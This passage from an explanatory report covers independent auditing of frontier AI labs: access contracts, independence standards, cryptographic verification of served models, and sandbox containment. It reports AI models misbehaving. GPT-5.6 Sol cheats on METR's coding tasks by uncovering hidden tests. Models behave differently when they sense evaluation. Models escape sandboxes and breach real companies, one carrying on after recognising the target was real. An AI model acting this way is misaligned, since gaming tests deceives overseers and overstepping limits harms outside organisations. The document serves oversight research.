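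That condition is the most restrictive of Apollo's published terms. An employee who wants to report an overlooked incident may stay silent if management will know about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing casual leaks, but it could protect its secrets with a list of forbidden subjects, without learning which employees want to talk.

### Personnel, payment, further requests and disputes

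OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are ordinary for people who will work with sensitive systems, but a developer could also use its approval power to keep out a persistent critic. The auditor should therefore be free to publish how many people the developer rejected and why it rejected each one.

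Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and desks. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Auditors cannot easily avoid such help, because only the developer can run a closed model.

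No list drawn up in advance will cover everything the auditor turns out to need, so Transluce may ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

Disputes about access or redaction go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. All of these steps are within OpenAI's organisation, and Transluce's published terms include no outside arbitrator or deadline for a decision. In a six-week assessment, a two-week argument over one set of logs would take up a third of the time, so a short deadline might help the auditor more than another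 level of appeal.

The table compares the main terms.

| Agreement | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can use | Control over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information freely |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Four claims about subversion | Relevant code, data, training results, checkpoints and monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses staff contacts and may withhold material on three grounds |
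| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides requests for more access |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; later, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The agreement fixes the run, and METR sets priorities within it |
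| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through the model's internals | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### The AEF-1 standard and the evaluators' letter

Auditors have tried to agree on common terms so that none has to negotiate alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. This standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR used AEF-1 for a May 2026 report on frontier risks, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. SecureBio applies its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, to all its model assessments.

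The provisions on independence have drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and examines several of them. AEF-1 calls the developer the "system provider".

- **Control (section 2.2).** The provider must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
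- **Ownership (section 2.4(3)).** The evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator.
- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor.

The word "simultaneously" allows someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, to truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also notes that during METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which the question did not require. A less careful evaluator could complete the same checklist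 without mentioning them.

Section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation, but not control by its rivals. An evaluator under Anthropic's financial control could assess OpenAI without breaking that section, although it would have to disclose any stake Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman applies this to Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could go ahead with the OpenAI work. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

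Bak-Coleman is right that these gaps exist, and they would be easy to close by adding a few questions to the checklist about the past four years, current job talks and close relatives. AEF-1 would still be a voluntary standard rather than a contract, and a developer that dislikes its terms can choose an evaluator that does not use it.

The forum addressed embedded auditors specifically in an open letter of 18 September 2026. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories set out five conditions:

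1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
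4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding should continue when such findings appear.
5. Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity, so the letter's conditions are partly terms that evaluators want for themselves. That doesn't make them unreasonable, and Anthropic accepted something close to the fifth condition within a month.

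### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September, Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. After OpenAI announced its four agreements, safety researchers told NPR that the terms gave far less access than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help auditors find their blind spots.

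Transluce wrote that the pilot gives it information outsiders have not generally had, but that this is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its description is harder to dismiss because it negotiated one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to play down its access.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the four organisations were good choices and welcomed the work, but he too concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessment, and did not mention the September pledge. He read this as a possible retreat and hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

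OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

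The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Access to "some of the same" resources, for selected models and with approved contacts, is less than an employee on a risk team has. The lack of a formal standard does not explain the difference, since Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier without one. OpenAI's best defence is that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

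An audit may still be useful if a pledge is broken. Transluce may be able to judge a defined set of tests without reading Slack. Apollo's claim about internal use depends more on that access, because employees' messages are one place where people would mention a model behaving strangely. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, so in December its terms could be judged mostly as written, rather than by how they worked in practice.

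### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR examined internal records of the incident and published a detailed report in August. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

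Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI cited their contact with outside safety organisations when it fired them. In posts that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned remaining employees that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

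OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not specify what the three had done.

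The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, and the November agreement with METR suggests that it did not. They also feared that colleagues would become reluctant to talk, which is harder to check from outside.

Whichever account is correct, the dispute shows why a contract should state what employees may tell the auditor. Staff who have to guess the limit will tend to say too little, and a developer that never wrote it down will struggle to prove that someone crossed it. OpenAI's list of approved contacts may help the employees on it, because they have clearer permission to speak, but it does not help anyone else. The evaluators' letter also has a gap, since its fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who help them.

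### Whether cooperation destroys independence

Sceptics of embedding argue that an auditor who works so closely with a company cannot remain independent of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. The developer decides which evaluators get access, what they see and whether they are invited back.

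Payment is the most familiar form of this problem. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Enron was worth more to it than the audit fee alone. Transluce and METR avoid the direct form of the problem by refusing payment. A plan in Tech Policy Press instead uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for building trusted assessors before a disaster occurs.

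The letter's ban on "other significant commercial business" deals with the Andersen problem, but it would exclude some large, capable firms. Accenture, a consulting company, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's model Claude. If Accenture also audited Anthropic, an unfavourable report could damage Accenture's own sales. It could put the auditors in a separate department, but both departments would still have the same owners. Accenture should therefore not serve as Anthropic's embedded evaluator under the letter's terms. It could still audit a developer with which it has no such business if it disclosed its tie to Anthropic.

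Goodfire is a less clear case. Mowshowitz thought that its work looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a financial interest in staying on good terms with a potential buyer.

An auditor that refuses payment can still be rewarded in other ways. If it needs access to next year's model, it has a reason not to offend the developer this year, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot remove that pressure. In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traced how people move between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do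 the most good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI.

These ties could bias findings in either direction. Evaluators who hope for a job at the developer would have a reason to write a mild report, while donors who fear catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. According to Bak-Coleman, some of those donors may also have stakes in AI companies, which AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose. He shows that the ties exist, but not that they changed a particular finding.

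METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. METR worked closely with OpenAI's staff and still published an account that embarrassed the company. But the attack was already public when METR began, so OpenAI had less to gain from a lenient report than if the attack had still been secret.

How much these ties matter depends on the task. Comparing a list of secret questions with a developer's training data is nearly mechanical, so a conflict of interest can do little to change the result. Apollo's search for subversion involves many judgements, including which leads to pursue and when to stop looking. An auditor hoping for a job at OpenAI might stop a little early without deciding to be dishonest.

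The safeguards on offer help most with pressure that leaves evidence. Outsiders can check a published list of refused requests, and several evaluators working separately can notice when one of them has been too lenient. An evaluator's private hope of a job leaves no evidence, so a clear ban on job talks works better there. California's AB 1405 has such a ban for 2029, but developers and auditors could put the same rule in their contracts now. Continued access is harder to protect, because somebody other than the developer would have to decide which auditor returns, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it will give up that choice.

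## Testing a model the auditor cannot take away

Even when a contract permits an auditor to test a model, the two parties must decide whose computers will run the test. Running it on the auditor's machines would give the auditor the weights, which developers guard. If it runs on the developer's machines, the developer can read the test questions, which auditors want to keep secret. Most arrangements protect the weights and rely on the developer's promise to protect the questions.

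*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the developer's half of this problem. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, carried out the study with support from Google, drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. The paper describes seven security risks, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords, and access left on after the work ends. It sets out technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk except tampering. It assigns all the technical controls to the developer, and all the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones to both parties.

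None of the paper's seven categories covers a developer learning the auditor's questions. The gap is understandable in a paper about the security of closed models, but an auditor that adopted the paper's controls unchanged would leave its own secrets unprotected.

### From the public interface to the model's internals

An auditor with an ordinary account needs little from the developer beyond permission to break its terms of service. This access shows the failures that customers would meet, but not what the model could do without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits may prevent the auditor from running enough tests for a statistically sound result. Even public access carries some risk for the developer, because a competitor who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation on them. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as medium and cite OpenAI's 2025 statement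 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way.

Testing the chemical-weapon claim requires an interface to a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off. The main danger is that a malicious evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's password, could misuse the model, for example to plan a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and regular searches for dormant accounts, which place very little burden on the auditor.

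The raw chain of thought helps an auditor tell whether a model cannot do a task or is holding back. It can also show that the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, calls this "evaluation awareness" and argues that it undermines tests based on outputs alone, since a deceptive model could behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

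Apollo's best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages where o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. To run this experiment, Apollo had to be able to rewrite the reasoning as well as read it.

Reading the chain of thought also fails when the model does not write down what it has noticed. Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in its Claude Mythos Preview model, partly with probes, which are simple detectors for patterns in a model's activations. Researchers build a probe by comparing activations from contrasting sets of prompts, such as those that look like tests and those that look like real use. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with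 0.8% for written awareness. An auditor with only the chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic found.

Fine-tuning goes further, because the auditor changes the model. The developer must supply the computing power and a training service that accepts the auditor's data without filtering it. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, since an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove the safety training. They recommend fine-tuning in an isolated environment. The developer can also restrict fine-tuning to a separate copy of the model and delete that copy afterwards. The auditor takes a risk too, because its training examples may reveal to the developer what the auditor is looking for.

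An auditor can study a model's activations without receiving its weights. It can ask the developer's server, for example, for the activations that a prompt produces in one layer, and the server returns only those numbers. The auditor can then look for signs of deception that don't appear in the output. But the numbers can reveal more than the developer intended. Charnock and colleagues cite research that worked out details of a model's size and architecture from next-word probabilities alone, and they warn that full access to activations and gradients might let someone recover some of the weights. Limiting the number and type of requests would reduce this risk, but it would also restrict what the auditor could test.

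Apollo wants evaluators to have access to a model's activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an evaluator suppress the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

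Apollo makes a good case that a model's outputs alone can't support a claim that it isn't deceptive. Its case that outsiders need every one of these tools is weaker, because its evidence on internals comes from Anthropic's own researchers, who know the model well. Apollo also sells evaluations of this kind of behaviour, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Its most practical proposal is parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This would shorten many arguments about what is "necessary", because the developer has already found the access useful. For the chemical-weapon claim, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, along with permission to fine-tune it, would probably be enough, unless the auditor suspects that the model is underperforming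 on purpose.

### On-site machines and secure enclaves

A developer can offer deeper access with less fear of theft if the auditor works in its offices, on a machine that cannot export data. The developer has to supply the room, the hardware, and staff to supervise and help. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening for such visits. Working on site suits audits that examine code, logs and activations together, and METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware in a similar way. It is less suited to tests whose questions must stay secret from the developer, because the questions end up on the developer's machine. Hurel and colleagues also warn that access to computing infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

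A secure enclave can protect both secrets. It is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a test that runs in one:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which program is running, which is called hardware attestation.
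3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
5. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It ran in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the usual $0.12. Most of that difference is due to the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

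The enclave model also scored lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, at 51.4% against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. This gap matters if the audit's conclusion is meant to cover the uncompressed model. Larger models also need several GPUs at once, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the available GPU enclaves did not support this.

Both parties must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several such products. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from different makers, which would make a false result harder to produce. But this would put the weights and questions in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

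### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one set of tests

A single overall score can conceal how a model earned it. METR met this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model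 it had tested with the same software.

The time horizon then depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

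METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes would treat finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. The usual method makes the most sense for a claim about useful software work, but for a claim that the model respects limits, the cheating is the important result.

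METR could query the model with and without safeguards and read its raw chain of thought, but its report does not specify which access exposed the cheating. Both published examples involve things the model did or submitted, so to see them METR needed complete records of the runs and knowledge of its own hidden tests, but not weights or activations. The raw chain of thought probably made METR more confident, because it can show whether a model broke a rule deliberately or came across an answer by accident.

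An auditor who received only the final scores would have counted successful cheating as success and reached the highest estimate. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave would have the same weakness, because it releases only one overall result. For a test like METR's, the enclave would have to give the auditor full transcripts, and the developer would probably want to check those for secrets first.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also warned that if a future model appears to misbehave less, it may only have learned to avoid detection. METR said that testing before release could not determine whether this had happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check.

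OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Linking the tested model to the one in use

Even a sound test covers only the model that answered the auditor's queries. Customers may later receive a newer version, a compressed version, or a cheaper model that the developer uses when demand is high. The safety result may then no longer apply, even if the developer did not intend to deceive anyone.

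Comparing outputs is the check that requires the fewest resources. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such method, which requires the auditor to have a faithful copy of the claimed model. The auditor can get one only if the model is open. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers use different settings, often without documenting them, so a difference in outputs does not prove that a provider has substituted another model. Substitution is hardest to detect when it affects only a small share of requests.

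A stronger method begins with a cryptographic commitment, in which the developer publishes a short fingerprint computed from the weights. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot feasibly find different weights that match it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not a product name. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the model it tested matches the fingerprint and, later, that customers' answers come from a model that also matches it.

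Hardware attestation can show that customers are using the model that was audited. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the audit runs in one enclave and a second enclave serves customers. The second enclave starts only if the fingerprint of the loaded model matches the one in the audit record, and each answer comes with a signature that links it to the audited model. The developer must serve customers from enclaves, so the cost continues after the audit ends.

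A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware maker. The developer expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers, and the proof lets a checker test random combinations of them without seeing the weights. If the developer has altered the calculation, such a combination will almost certainly fail. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to audits. Its system uses zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check, to let a developer prove that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public test questions. Because the questions are public, this design protects only the developer's secret.

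Early proofs were too slow for large models. One system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The paper's method records the whole calculation in a commitment and then reveals randomly chosen parts. This method is thousands of times faster, but it gives a weaker guarantee, and each proof discloses the weights it checks.

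On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters (weights). Maverick is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. The developer first spends 39 minutes preparing a commitment that covers about 16 million requests.

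Two other systems from late 2026 make different compromises. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model and every token of its reply, but the proof is not zero-knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open models. Lim and Yong reached 70 billion parameters by dividing the calculation into 163 chunks and proving only five, including the first and last.

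| Method | Largest model in the comparison | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of GPU use | Trust in the hardware maker |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 to check | Speed |
| Revealing random parts (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | 7 billion | 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check | Weaker guarantee; discloses some weights |
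| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time; 17 seconds to check | At most 1,024 tokens; mixtures of experts only |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 19 to check | Does not hide the weights |
| Sampled chunks (Lim and Yong) | 70 billion | 21 minutes to prove five chunks, 46 seconds to check | Says nothing about the other 158 chunks |

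A more basic difficulty for FlashProve, Sable, and Lim and Yong's system is that models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and how many requests it handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that always gives exactly the same result, so each system proves an integer version of the model instead.

The integer version of a model can choose different words from the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies from Maverick with the integer version's preferred tokens, and no reply matched at every position. Solberg found that the two versions of one model agreed at 86.3% of positions. But for two other models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, so its overall ability may differ little.

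A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the same integer version that the auditor tested, but for now this would be a severe restriction. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve also rules out random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

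### A spot check of 60 requests

A developer does not have to prove every answer. It can commit to all of them and prove a few that the auditor picks. Each party has its own steps:

1. **The developer** publishes a commitment to the model's weights before the audit begins.
2. **The auditor** confirms that the model it tests matches that commitment.
3. **The developer** records a commitment for every customer request, covering the prompt, the answer and the calculation, and gives the auditor the full list of commitments.
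4. **The auditor** then picks 60 requests at random.
5. **The developer** opens those 60 by revealing the committed records and proving which model produced each answer.
6. **The auditor** checks the proofs and counts any that are missing or late as failures.

Suppose that 5% of requests go to a different model. A randomly chosen request then has a 95% chance of being genuine, and the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. The chance of catching at least one substitution is therefore

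1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954, or about 95%.

A sample of k requests catches a substitution rate of p with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 1% of requests went to a substitute model, a sample of 60 would catch a substitution about 45% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 requests to reach 95%. At 0.1%, it would need nearly 3,000. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that substitution isn't common, but it cannot rule out rare substitution.

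The calculation assumes the list is complete, because the auditor cannot pick a request that the developer left off. The auditor can test this by sending some requests from ordinary customer accounts and checking that they appear on the list. Requests from the developer's staff also need to be on the list if the safety claim covers use inside the company.

The developer must also commit before it knows which requests the auditor will pick. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) explains that if the auditor asks for evidence only after the service has answered, a dishonest provider can serve customers from a cheaper model and run the advertised one just to produce the evidence.

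The choice of sample must also be unpredictable. Some systems calculate the sample from the developer's commitments, which lets the developer try different commitments until the sample misses the false ones. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small, older model. They recommend choosing the sample with a random number that the auditor or a public source issues only after the developer has fixed its commitments.

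Finally, the formula assumes that opening a substituted request always exposes it. A full proof nearly guarantees this, but a partial one may not. In Lim and Yong's 70-billion-parameter test, each chunk other than the first and last had a 3 in 161 chance of being checked. If a cheating developer could confine the false calculation to one such chunk, 60 openings would expose it only about 5% of the time. Lim and Yong treat this as a worst case.

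The fifth step raises a privacy problem, because an opened request may contain a customer's personal data. *IMMACULATE* (2026) avoids this by having the auditor pose as a normal customer and send its own questions. The auditor reveals its identity only after receiving the answers, and then demands proof. The 95% figure still holds if the auditor sends 60 such questions and the developer can't tell them apart from other traffic.

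At FlashProve's reported speed, proving 60 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one GPU a little over nine minutes. The auditor would need about 17 minutes to check the proofs, which would occupy about 1.1 gigabytes. Time and storage are therefore not the main obstacles to a spot check of this size. A developer would still have to serve a model that FlashProve can handle, keep a commitment for every request and let someone else choose which commitments to open.

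## Keeping a hazardous test contained

Some safety tests can harm people who have no part in the audit. To find out how well a model can hack, an auditor gives it a target to break into and lets it work as an agent, issuing commands over many steps without human help. The developer usually switches off the classifiers that would block an attack, so the main protection for everyone else is the sandbox, a group of machines that should have no connection to the outside world.

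The developer often runs the model while an outside firm runs the sandbox. Containment is then a joint task, because each party can verify only part of it. The firm can inspect its network settings, but it needs the model to find out how hard the model will try to get past them. The developer can read transcripts of the model's reasoning, its commands and the machines' output, but it usually cannot inspect the firm's network. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy such tests, argues that contracts should cover this infrastructure as well as the individual test.

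The firm can check alone that nobody has left a connection open, but the developer and the auditor must work together to establish the stronger claim that the model being tested cannot escape. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so a sandbox that passes an ordinary inspection may still fail to contain a capable model.

### Five checks and who can do them

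1. **Network isolation.** The firm blocks every route to the internet and confirms from inside the sandbox that the block works. The developer can confirm this separately by asking the model, in a trial run, to open a public web page. Finding less obvious weaknesses takes both parties, because it requires the model and the sandbox together.
2. **Authorised targets.** The firm checks that the fictional companies in its scenario don't share names or web addresses with real ones. The author of the prompt, who may work for either party, lists what the model may attack.
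3. **Live monitoring.** The firm can watch the network traffic, and the developer can watch the model's reasoning and commands.
4. **Stop authority.** Either party can end a run, the firm by shutting down its machines and the developer by cutting off the model. They need to agree who will do it, or each may wait for the other.
5. **Incident notice.** Whoever discovers a breach tells the other party, and one of them tells the victims. Only the firm knows which of its other customers used the same sandbox.

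### The breaches in Irregular's tests

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations during tests by Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses models' hacking abilities before release. Irregular had 50 employees, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*.

Anthropic gave the first detailed account on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target.

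- **Claude Opus 4.7** entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. It did so in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then got into the infrastructure of a security company that had installed the package.
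- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's first search missed transcripts that revealed a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found them in August while gathering material that METR had requested for an independent investigation. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

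Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability" at another company, according to a statement reported by Hadas Gold for CNN. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites sources who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the company's internal systems. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. OpenAI also disclosed that a model had attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name.

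| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
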